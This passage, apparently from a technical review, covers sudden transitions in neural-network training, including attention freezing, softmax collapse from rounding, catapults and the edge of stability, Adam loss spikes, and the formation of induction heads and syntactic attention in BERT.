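Tian and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two next tokens and a vocabulary of 30, in which 10 tokens were common to both next tokens and each next token had 10 distinct ones. With both learning rates at 1, attention concentrated on the most frequent distinct tokens. Raising η_Y to 10 made training converge faster and left attention more evenly spread. Neither setting meets the theorem's conditions, because the decoder was no faster than attention in the first and η_Y was far above 1 in the second. The predicted direction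 of the effect therefore seems to hold beyond the conditions covered by the proof.

With more next tokens, attention became sparser as η_Z increased. Increasing η_Y made it less sparse only once η_Y reached about twice η_Z, which fits the assumption that the decoder has to learn faster. All these runs used stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, attention settled on different sets of distinct tokens depending on the learning rate, which the theory does not cover.

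Tian and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with one and three layers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Attention in the first layer became sparse and then froze, even though the learning rate stayed constant. This is evidence that a freeze also occurs with real text and several layers, but it does not support the value of t₀, because real text does not have K equally frequent next tokens.

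### Adding a feed-forward layer

*Scan and Snap* leaves out the feed-forward layer and the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *JoMA*, include both. They show that the attention scores follow directly from the weights of the feed-forward layer, so nobody has to solve for the two separately:

score of token i = ½ × (sum of vᵢ² over all hidden units) + constant

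Here vᵢ is a hidden unit's incoming weight from token i. The relation holds because the gradient of the score equals the gradient of vᵢ multiplied by vᵢ, summed over the hidden units. The score therefore changes at the rate vᵢ × dvᵢ/dt, which is the rate of change of vᵢ²/2. Δa = w²/2 is the same relation in the model of Zucchet and colleagues.

The relation is exact when the attention weights are the exponentials of the scores, without the softmax's denominator. For the full softmax, it needs a correction term and further assumptions, including that average attention stays constant. In simulations with softmax attention, the predicted scores still correlated strongly with the true ones.

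JoMA also assumes that the error signal from the layers above stays constant on average. This rules out the shrinking signal that freezes attention in *Scan and Snap*, so JoMA's results apply only before the signal has shrunk much.

#### Constant activation derivative

If the hidden units are linear, their activation derivative is always 1, and for a single hidden unit

dvᵢ/dt = Dᵢ × e^(vᵢ²/2)

where Dᵢ is larger for tokens that are frequent and informative. This is the equation that produced the jump in the model of Zucchet and colleagues, and its solution becomes infinite after a finite time, 1.25/Dᵢ. The token with the largest Dᵢ gets there first. The others are then still at finite values, because erf(vᵢ/√2)/Dᵢ is the same for all tokens, where erf is the Gauss error function. (The paper prints vᵢ/2 inside erf, but integrating its equation gives vᵢ/√2.) If the two largest values are 1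 and 0.8, the second weight has only reached 1.28 when the first becomes infinite.

In JoMA, attention therefore ends up entirely on one token, which *Scan and Snap* says will not happen within any realistic time. The papers differ because JoMA keeps the error constant. In a real network, the error would shrink as the leading weight grew, and attention would change more slowly long before any weight became infinite.

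#### Varying activation derivative

With a nonlinear activation function, the activation derivative changes during training, and each weight approaches a finite target μᵢ. Near the solution, the JoMA equation is

dvᵢ/dt ∝ (μᵢ − vᵢ) × e^(vᵢ²/2)

The exponential comes from attention and makes the larger weights change faster. Tian and colleagues conclude that large components converge "much faster" than small ones. Attention would then become sparse at first, as the network learns the most prominent tokens, and denser later, as it learns the others.

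The size of this effect depends on the targets. By the theorem, the convergence rates of two components have the ratio e^((μ₁² − μ₂²)/2). In the derivation, the targets form a vector of length 1, so no μᵢ² can exceed 1, and the ratio is at most e^½, or 1.65. For components of 0.5 and 0.1, it is only 1.13. Even at the maximum ratio, when the large component has closed 99 percent of its gap, the small one has closed about 94 percent.

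This is too little for a visible rebound. With two tokens whose targets have squares of 0.8 and 0.2, and both weights starting at zero, the difference between v₁² and v₂² overshoots its final value of 0.6 by only about 0.0002. Components well above 1 would make a large difference; targets of 3 and 1, for example, would give a ratio of 55. Many hidden units could have a similar effect, since each score sums their squared weights. The claim may therefore hold in real networks, but the derivation for a single unit with unit-length targets does not support "much faster".

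In experiments with one-layer transformers trained on WikiText, the entropy of attention (how evenly attention is spread) first fell and then rebounded. The top layers of deeper networks behaved similarly, and the lower layers less so. A large learning rate made attention extremely sparse, as in *Scan and Snap*.

Tian and colleagues also examined public checkpoints of Pythia and of OPT, another family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The fall and rise in attention was less distinct in these models. The pattern was clearer in the stable rank of the feed-forward layers' incoming weights, which fell and recovered in the top layers but only fell in the bottom ones. Since JoMA links these weights to attention, this is indirect support, but it doesn't show that the factor e^(vᵢ²/2) causes the rebound.

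### Dropping more assumptions

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) drops several assumptions of *Scan and Snap*. Its transformer can have several layers, with position information and residual connections, and it learns from natural text. All the weights train together at the same learning rate η. The theory still leaves out the feed-forward layers and covers only the start of training from very small weights.

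For this stage, the paper expands each gradient and keeps only its largest term. After s steps, the output matrix is approximately sη times a table of which token follows which. The value matrices grow like s²η² and combine this table with another of which tokens tend to appear earlier in the text. After the first few steps, the attention weights grow like s⁴η⁴. Doubling the number of steps therefore makes the output matrix about twice as large, the value matrices about four times and the attention weights about 16 times.

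This order follows from the product rule. The gradient of the attention weights contains the output and value matrices, so it stays tiny until both have grown. Tian and colleagues had to assume that the decoder learns faster than attention, but here it does so without a higher learning rate.

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on simple children's stories, with contexts of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005. For these values, the theorem guarantees the approximation for only the first five steps, but the formulas stayed accurate for much longer. Over 100 passes through the data, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998. With a learning rate ten times as high, it was still above 0.7 at the end, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

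In Pythia-1.4B, the associations between tokens also matched the predicted ones closely at first, then diverged, starting in the earlier layers. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so these results support the formulas for what the weights encode but not the powers of s. They also don't test the freeze, because the model's predictions have hardly changed at this stage and the output error is still large.

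### When rounding makes the gradient exactly zero

In exact arithmetic, the output error never reaches zero, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough error rounds to zero. To compute the correct token's probability, the usual code adds the exponentials of all logits, scaled so that the largest is 1. If the correct token's exponential is the largest and the others add up to a small enough number, the sum rounds to exactly 1. The loss and the gradient at the correct token's logit are then exactly 0. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues call this *softmax collapse* in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025).

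*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives thresholds that correspond to an output error of about 0.004 in the 16-bit format bfloat16, 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻¹⁶ in 64-bit arithmetic. Under plain gradient descent, the decoder in the table above would reach the first threshold after about 2,700 steps and the second after about 170 million, so 32-bit rounding would rarely matter. Adam reaches these thresholds much sooner, because its rescaling largely cancels the slowdown.

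Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113, without weight decay. Accuracy on new examples stopped improving when softmax collapse began, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. With little training data, it happened before the networks had made any progress on new examples. To check that rounding was the cause, they set the correct answer's gradient to zero, which stopped learning in much the same way. When they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive inputs, the networks kept learning and eventually generalised.

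These networks reach the rounding limit because, once they have fitted the training data, most of the gradient points along their existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. Following the gradient then mainly scales up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction.

Some of this also happens in language models. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, trained a GPT model with 110 million parameters and found that about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. These were highly predictable tokens, such as "org" in the web address "example.org". This does not freeze the model, because it affects only about 3 percent of tokens, and those tokens would have had almost no gradient even with exact arithmetic.

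### How a rounding freeze can end in a jump

Rounding removes only the gradient at the correct token's logit. The wrong tokens' logits still receive tiny gradients that push them down. Normally, the gradients at all the logits add up to zero, so the average of the output layer's weight vectors doesn't change. Without the correct token's gradient, this average drifts in the opposite direction from the average output of the last hidden layer. That drift pushes the hidden layer's average output away from the weights.

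Liu and colleagues show that each of the two averages then grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially, as c and d do in the two-layer equations. This growth eventually brings some examples back above the rounding threshold, and their gradients suddenly return. By then Adam has been dividing by extremely small gradients for a long time, so it takes a very large step. In one run, the typical change in a weight per step rose from about 0.00001 to 0.0004, and the loss jumped back to the level of random guessing.

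Earlier researchers called these spikes *slingshots* and usually attributed them to the optimiser's dynamics. Liu and colleagues removed them by computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic and leaving the rest of training in 32-bit, which is strong evidence that rounding triggers them. Adam's large steps are also necessary, since the spikes disappeared when the researchers raised ε, a small constant that Adam adds to the number it divides by, from its usual 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵.

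Barron and colleagues use Adam's ε to calculate where the output error settles when training includes weight decay. Adam's steps stay nearly full size until the gradient falls to about ε. The steps then shrink until weight decay balances them, so the output error should settle near ε. In their experiments on modular addition, it settled at about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ for ε = 10⁻⁸ and 1.3 × 10⁻¹² for ε = 10⁻¹².

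The calculation also shows when to expect spikes. With the usual ε, the error would settle only below the 32-bit threshold of 6 × 10⁻⁸, so rounding interferes before it gets there. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the error settles just above that threshold.

These measurements needed a loss function without the rounding problem. If q is the sum of the other exponentials, the usual code computes the correct token's gradient as 1/(1 + q) − 1, which rounds to 0 for small q. Barron and colleagues compute −q/(1 + q) instead, which is mathematically equal but stays precise when q is small. The spikes disappeared with this change.

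The spikes harm some networks but not others. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, accuracy on new examples jumped with each spike. Barron and colleagues think this happens when a network normalises its last hidden layer and has no weight decay, because a spike then enlarges the weights, which acts like lowering the learning rate. In a network with neither normalisation nor weight decay, a single spike cut accuracy on new examples from 61 to 23 percent, while the same network with the corrected loss reached 85 percent.

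## Jumps caused by a step size that is too large

Gradient descent takes steps of finite length, and a step that is too long carries the weights past a minimum and up the other side. This can cause sudden changes that cannot occur under gradient flow, where the weights always move downhill and so the loss never rises.

### The stability threshold

Take the loss ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ now stands for the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes with x. The slope is λx, so one step of gradient descent gives

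new x = (1 − ηλ) × old x

If ηλ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. If ηλ is above 2, each step lands further away, on alternating sides. Training is therefore unstable once λ exceeds 2/η.

For η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. With λ = 19, the factor is −0.9, and the displacement shrinks to a tenth in about 22 steps. With λ = 21, the factor is −1.1, and the displacement grows tenfold in about 24 steps while the loss grows a hundredfold. At that rate, a displacement of one millionth takes about 145 steps to reach 1, so a quiet period precedes this kind of jump too.

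With many weights, the curvature differs between directions. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, is called the *sharpness*. On an exactly quadratic loss, training diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η, even if every other direction is stable.

### The catapult effect

The curvature of a neural network's loss changes with the weights, which can stop the growth. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, show this with a linear network that has n hidden units, a single input of 1 and a target of 0. Its output is f = (u·v)/√n, where u and v are the lists of incoming and outgoing weights, and its loss is ½f². For a wide network, the curvature is close to λ, the sum of all squared weights divided by n. One training step gives exactly

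new f = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) × f

new λ = λ − (ηf²/n) × (4 − ηλ)

While f is small, λ hardly changes and f grows as it would on a quadratic loss. Once f² is comparable to n, λ falls quickly, provided that ηλ is below 4. When λ has dropped below 2/η, the output shrinks again. For n = 1,000, η = 1.25 and a starting output of 1, the equations give the following course:

| Step | Loss | Curvature λ (threshold 1.6) |
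|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 24 | 1.92 |
| 7 | 55 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 15 | 1.13 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 1.02 |

The loss rises about 110-fold before it collapses, and the sum of squared weights falls by half. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the *catapult effect*. In their model, it occurs when the step size η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the curvature at the start. Smaller steps leave the curvature almost unchanged, and larger ones make training diverge. They measured an upper limit of about 12/λ₀ for ReLU networks trained with squared error. The growth phase lasts a number of steps proportional to ln n, so in practice it occurs within roughly the first 100 steps.

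A network with two weights shows why training ends in a flatter region. Farid fits the product w₁w₂ to a target of 1 with η = 0.95, starting near w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 0.4. The loss rises tenfold in two steps, and the weights then settle at a minimum with a curvature of 2.01, just below the threshold of 2.11. Gradient flow would keep the difference w₁² − w₂² constant, as in the product model, here at 2.4, and would end at a minimum with a curvature of 3.1. A finite step multiplies that difference by 1 − η²e², where e is the error. Large errors therefore bring the two weights closer to being equal, as they are at the flattest minimum.

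Meltzer, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Catapult dynamics and phase transitions in quadratic nets*, prove that catapults occur in a wider class of models, including two-layer ReLU networks. They show that for some step sizes above the threshold, the weights shrink whenever the loss is large. However, at still larger step sizes, their ReLU networks trained successfully even though the weights could grow considerably.

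### The edge of stability

A step size that is safe at the start may become too large later. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that sharpness tends to rise during training, which they call *progressive sharpening*. When they approximated gradient flow on an image network, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228. Gradient descent would have needed a step size below 0.0009 to keep that peak under the stability threshold. They could not explain the rise, but found that it was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

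With ordinary step sizes, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, a regime called the *edge of stability*. In one run with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 2/η = 200 and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The loss kept falling until the swings grew large enough to make it spike, about 215 steps after the sharpness reached 200. Training didn't diverge, and the loss continued to fall over longer stretches, with many short rises.

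Damian, Nichani and Lee explained this by a feedback between the swings and the sharpness, which Farid writes as

new q = (1 − ηλ) × q

new λ = λ + η(α − βq²)

Here q is the displacement along the sharpest direction, α is the speed of progressive sharpening, and β measures how strongly the sharpness depends on the weights. The swings grow while the sharpness λ is above 2/η. Once βq² exceeds α, the sharpness starts to fall, and the swings shrink when it drops below 2/η. *Edge Flow* (2026) replaces gradient flow with a different continuous-time model that reproduces the loss spikes and the oscillating sharpness.

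A sharpness above 2/η is therefore not enough to predict divergence. Farid trained a one-block transformer on full batches with many step sizes. In the 144 runs that trained successfully, the final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times 2/η. In a sample of these runs, the curvature exceeded 2/η in two to six directions at once, but the average curvature along the steps the optimiser took matched 2/η to within 0.2 percent.

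Small batches and other optimisers change the threshold. Under stochastic gradient descent, sharpness settles below 2/η, which *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) attributes to gradient noise adding to the swings. Smaller batches lower the sharpness further. For Adam, the relevant curvature includes the optimiser's rescaling of each weight, and momentum raises the limit. With the common momentum setting of 0.9 and no weight decay, the limit is 38/η.

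Language models also reach the edge of stability, though not always. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, compensated for its negative curvature, and simulated further training at several learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation stayed bounded at the actual learning rate but diverged at a slightly higher one. Training was no longer this close to the limit after a large enough cut in the learning rate, nor was it in runs with small batches. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, found evidence of the sharpening itself in larger models, using checkpoints of OLMo-2 with up to 7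 billion parameters.

### A step size that decides what the network learns

Large steps can also lead a network to a solution that small steps never reach. *Learning threshold neurons via the edge of stability* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that has to output the sign of a signal. The signal is in one of the input's d coordinates, and every coordinate also contains random noise. A good solution uses *threshold neurons*, which are ReLU units with a negative bias b. They ignore small inputs and so filter out most of the noise.

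Their proof concerns a simplified model with two numbers, the bias b and the combined outgoing weight A. Let g(b) be the average output of a ReLU unit with bias b when its input is standard normal noise. Near A = 0, the curvature in the direction of A is ½d²g(b)². Training starts at b = 0, where g(b)² = 1/(2π), so the curvature is d²/(4π). It exceeds 2/η when

η > 8π/d²

Below this threshold, A settles at zero and the bias ends within about 1/d² of zero, so no threshold neuron forms. Above it, A swings from side to side, and each swing pushes the bias further down. The swings continue until g(b) is small enough to bring the curvature below 2/η. At η = 10π/d² the bias ends below −0.087, and at twice the threshold it ends below −0.26.

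For d = 200, the predicted threshold is 0.00063. Ahn and colleagues trained the corresponding ReLU network with different step sizes, keeping the step size times the number of steps constant, and saw a sharp change near that value. Anyone who knows d can calculate the threshold before training. The theorem covers only the simplified model, which follows the ReLU network closely early in training. It predicts which step sizes produce threshold neurons, but not when they form.

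### Loss spikes in transformers

In large training runs, the loss sometimes rises sharply, and it doesn't always recover. Farid considers it an open question whether these spikes are catapults, crossings of the stability threshold or escapes from one region of the loss to another. In experiments, researchers have identified several processes that precede the spikes.

#### Adam's memory of old gradients

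Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of v, a running average of its squared gradients. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that this division alone can cause a spike. On the loss ½x², whose curvature is always 1, gradient descent converges for any step size η below 2, but Adam spikes at far smaller step sizes. As x approaches 0, the gradients and v shrink, so the effective step η/√v grows until it reaches about 38, the stability limit for a momentum setting of 0.9.

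The gradients then grow again, but v responds late. It keeps a fraction β₂ of its old value at each step, so it can keep falling while the new gradients are still small compared with earlier ones. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the instability began at step 782, but v didn't start to rise until step 845. With β₂ = 0.5 and lower momentum, v responded almost immediately, and only small oscillations occurred.

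Bai and colleagues found the same sequence in a transformer with about 10 million parameters. Before each of its seven spikes, v decayed in parts of the network at almost exactly the rate β₂. In a model with 187 million parameters, lowering β₂ made spikes rarer. Spikes in a set of chemistry models followed a similar pattern. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that combining a low β₂ with a change in where the network normalises its signals prevented them. A much lower learning rate also prevented them, but slowed training and raised the final loss.

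#### Growing attention logits

Attention logits, the scores that enter the attention softmax, can grow until almost all attention falls on one token. *MERIT* (2025) describes a sharp rise of this kind in GPT models trained with large batches, which need higher learning rates.

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, trained models with 540 million parameters, using 20 random seeds for each setting. They measured the largest attention logit at step 1,000, about when the earliest divergence occurred. On clean data with high learning rates, every run that diverged had a largest logit above about 4,000. Some runs above that value remained stable, so exceeding it indicated that the learning rate was risky, but not that the run would certainly diverge.

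At a lower learning rate, none of the 20 runs on clean data diverged. When they inserted random tokens into the text, some runs did, with a logit threshold of only about 1,800. The safe range therefore depends on the data as well as the step size.

#### Growing output logits and rounding

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, study failures that appear only late in training. They trained two models with 404 million parameters at different learning rates, normalising queries and keys to prevent attention logits from growing. The two loss curves were nearly the same for most of training, until the model with the higher learning rate began to deteriorate and never recovered.

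Before these failures, the output logits grew very large. Adam's rescaling causes part of this growth by shifting the average of all logits. In exact arithmetic this shift has no effect, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. In 16-bit arithmetic, large logits leave too little precision for those differences. In a smaller model, the output layer failed earliest when it used only 16-bit numbers and later with mixed precision. With 32-bit numbers it stayed stable throughout, although its logits also grew. A high learning rate can thus make the logits drift, and whether the drift ends in a spike depends on numerical precision.

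### Distinguishing an instability from a plateau escape

A rise in the loss before it falls is the first clue that a jump is a catapult or a spike. When small steps take the weights away from a saddle point, the loss falls without rising first. Random batches make every loss curve jitter, so the rise has to be large compared with the usual fluctuations. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on training a language model, identifies spikes by comparing the loss with its median over roughly the last 1 percent of training.

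A more reliable test is to return to a checkpoint before the jump and train again with a smaller step size. As Cai and colleagues point out, a smaller step only slows the escape along a direction of negative curvature, but it can remove an instability caused by positive curvature. Two directions that look alike at η = 0.1 show the difference:

| Curvature | Factor per step at η = 0.1 | Factor per step at η = 0.05 |
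|---|---|---|
| −1 (near a saddle point) | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 21 (too sharp for the step) | −1.1 | −0.05 |

At a step size of η = 0.1, both displacements grow tenfold in about 24 steps. At η = 0.05, the first displacement takes about 47 steps to grow tenfold, so the step size times the number of steps is nearly unchanged. The second displacement vanishes almost immediately at this smaller step size.

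The sign of the factor can also be checked, because the weights alternate from side to side along an unstable direction. This check works best with plain gradient descent near the threshold. In Farid's transformer, the loss alternated almost perfectly at small step sizes but much less regularly at large ones. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Muon, an optimiser that reshapes each matrix of gradients before taking a step. They found that successive updates were far from exact reversals even when the expected loss change was close to zero.

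The comparison of step sizes should cover only the jump in question, because a smaller step may just delay the next instability. When Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold. If the jump is a late spike in a language model, the run is also worth repeating with the original step size and a 32-bit output layer. If the spike disappears, rounding contributed to it.

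## Sudden transitions observed in language models

In the best-documented sudden transition, language models learn to repeat patterns from earlier in a text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this transition to pairs of attention heads that form early in training.

### The two-head circuit

Suppose the name "Dursleys" consists of the tokens "Durs" and "leys", and a text that has already used the name reaches "Durs" again. Two heads in different layers can then complete it:

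1. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at "leys" therefore also records that "Durs" came before it.
2. An *induction head* in a later layer looks for a position whose preceding token matches the current one. It finds "leys", attends to it and raises its logit.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred during training. It needs both heads because an attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions. Without the previous-token head, the vector at "leys" contains no information about which token came before it, so a one-layer transformer cannot form an ordinary induction head.

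Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, checked this mechanism in two-layer models. Removing the previous-token head raised the loss, and replacing it with exact previous-token attention recovered 99 percent of the increase. Replacing the induction head with a simple matching rule recovered about 65 percent, so real induction heads do somewhat more than the rule describes.

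### The window in which induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues measured *in-context learning*, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

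Induction heads formed during the same period of training. The loss curve also had a bump then, the only time it became steeper instead of flatter. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

Some predictions got worse during the jump. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. We would expect this from a mechanism that copies whatever followed the same word last time.

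The jump is less abrupt than the word suggests. It lasts for half the time from the start of training to the end of the jump, a ratio of 0.5 by the criterion of Saxe and colleagues. It looks sudden on a plot of a whole run because large models train for much longer afterwards, so the jump comes only 1 or 2 percent of the way through.

#### How closely the checkpoints follow the jump

The evidence comes from 34 models, and its time resolution varies greatly. The small models had one to six layers and trained for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saved a checkpoint of each every 50 steps. The jump in these models came between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, so roughly 40 checkpoints cover it.

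The larger models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Each has only 14 or 15 checkpoints, and the step number doubles from one checkpoint to the next. At step 2,048, the models had been trained on 2.15 billion tokens. For those that kept the same number of tokens per step, the next two checkpoints are at 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. These models therefore have only one checkpoint between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, too few to show how long the change took.

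The similar timing across models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order. However, small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change. In the small models, the learning rate rose until 1.5 billion tokens, so it was still rising when their jump began.

### Moving the jump by changing the architecture

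To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues made them easier to form. An attention score compares a *query* vector at the current position with a *key* vector at an earlier one. They mixed each key with the key before it:

new key at position j = σ(a) × key at j + (1 − σ(a)) × key at j − 1

Here σ is the sigmoid and a is a trainable number for each head. A single head can now match on the preceding token without help from another layer. With this change, one-layer models also acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier.

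"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes experiments that removed individual attention heads from trained small models. In models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. The paper does not include this test for the larger models, where the evidence is mainly that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves.

Olsson and colleagues also raise the possibility that, in large models, the jump is the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be one of several results of the jump, and other combinations of heads could account for part of the improvement.

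### Why the parts of a circuit appear together

An induction head and a previous-token head are each of little use without the other, so by the product rule, each should stall until the other has begun to form. In small models, researchers can see which head begins to form first.

#### A model with three numbers

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a network with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a classifier. In the standard setting, each input contains eight items with their labels, then a ninth item whose label the network has to predict. There are 32 possible labels.

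Accuracy first rises slowly, as the network learns to guess one of the eight labels in the context instead of any of the 32. Attention in the first layer is still evenly spread. Then the first layer starts attending to the previous token at the same time as the second layer starts attending to the correct label, and accuracy jumps to nearly 100 percent.

Reddy reproduces this course with three numbers that all start at zero. Let p be the strength of previous-token attention in the first layer, m the strength of matching in the second, and r how well the classifier reads a label that attention passes to it. With N labels in the context and M possible labels,

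y = m × e^p/(e^p + N)

loss = ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (M − N)e^(−z′))

z = r(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N)  and  z′ = r × e^y/(e^y + 2N)

The quantity y is how far the correct label's attention score exceeds the others'. The quantity z is how far the correct label's logit exceeds the logits of the other labels in the context, and z′ is how far it exceeds the logits of labels outside the context.

At the start, only r has a nonzero gradient, of size (M − N)/(M(2N + 1)), or 0.044 for N = 8 and M = 32. The gradient of m contains r as a factor. While m and p are still zero, the gradient of m is 0.006 when r reaches 1 and 0.06 when r reaches 10. The gradient of p contains both r and m, so p changes last. The classifier therefore learns slowly on its own, which eventually causes the two attention layers to learn. The order is the same in the model of Zucchet and colleagues, where the output weight grows before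 attention does.

If every possible label appears in the context, M equals N and the gradient of r is also zero at the start. The starting point is then a saddle like the one in the product model. Training reaches the induction solution if m and r both begin slightly positive, but ends at a poorer minimum if both begin slightly negative.

Reddy tested this in a network whose attention had only three trainable numbers, using eight labels that all appeared in every context. Two of six runs learned the task, and the other four settled slowly on a poorer solution. The full network didn't learn reliably either. So guessing among the labels in the context, an easy partial solution, can help a network reach the harder one. But the three-number model leaves out random noise in training, and larger models may use other mechanisms.

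#### Supplying some parts and training the others

Reddy inferred the roles of the parts mainly from the order in which they develop. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested the parts directly by *clamping*, which means holding chosen activations at the values a finished circuit would produce while the rest of the network trains. They used a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. It receives two labelled images and a third image from the same class as one of them, and has to give the matching label.

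The ordinary network stays on a plateau at 50 percent accuracy, where it gives equal weight to the two labels in the context, and then jumps to 99.99 percent. For the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues left only one head active in the second layer:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a jump of about 200,000 steps |
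| Attention to the previous token | All other parts | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a jump of about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a jump of about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

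Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the first layer, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. Matching and copying each develop smoothly once the rest of the circuit is in place, and a plateau appears when at least two parts have to develop together. Researchers had often assumed that copying was easy and had focused on how the head finds the right token.

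Using more image classes slowed the matching part, and using more labels slowed the copying part. Neither change slowed the other part, but each delayed the jump in the full network.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the result with a product of three vectors, which behaves like the chain of small weights in the product model. The comparison explains the plateau, but not why supplying the first layer shortened the jump itself, because a shorter chain mainly shortens the plateau.

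The full network also formed more induction heads than it needed. Each second-layer head could learn the task when the others were switched off throughout training, but the jump came later. In the finished network, the strongest head alone reached about 98 percent accuracy, and so did the other heads combined. Removing one head at a time can therefore make an important head look dispensable.

### Syntactic attention and grammar in BERT

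A sudden change inside a network can come before the ability that depends on it. Chen and colleagues trained BERT models and tracked attention between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object. The models had 12 layers, and the analysis covers the first 300,000 training steps of three runs.

The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads abruptly began to attend to grammatical neighbours. Chen and colleagues measured this by how often the strongest attention link matched the grammatical link marked by human annotators. This match rate soon levelled off while the loss kept falling. Accuracy then began to rise suddenly on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

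To find out whether the attention pattern was necessary, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatical neighbours. After 100,000 steps, the models compared as follows:

| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
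| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

With the penalty in place throughout, neither jump clearly occurred. This is good evidence that the sudden rise in grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention. But guessing gives 50 percent on BLiMP, so the penalized model, at 67 percent, still made about 70 percent of the usual improvement over chance. It must have learned much of what the test measures in some other way. Rewarding syntactic attention instead left BLiMP accuracy unchanged and made the loss much worse.

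The penalised models had a different sudden change in the loss at about 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy that competes with syntactic attention. Removing the penalty well before that point made the jump in syntactic attention earlier and larger. Keeping the penalty for longer made the jump later and weaker, until it no longer appeared. The models were worst when the penalty was removed during the change in the loss. The small benefit of a 3,000-step penalty was no longer significant after longer training.

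### The local learning coefficient

Induction heads and syntactic attention are easy to track because researchers know what to look for. Researchers can use the *local learning coefficient* to look for changes without knowing the mechanism in advance. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same predictions.

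Let w* be a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of ε:

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^k

Some cases also have a logarithmic factor. The exponent k is the local learning coefficient. A few small examples, with the minimum at zero, show what it measures:

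| Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 |
| u² (v has no effect) | ½ |
| u²v² | ½ |
| u⁴ + v⁴ | ½ |

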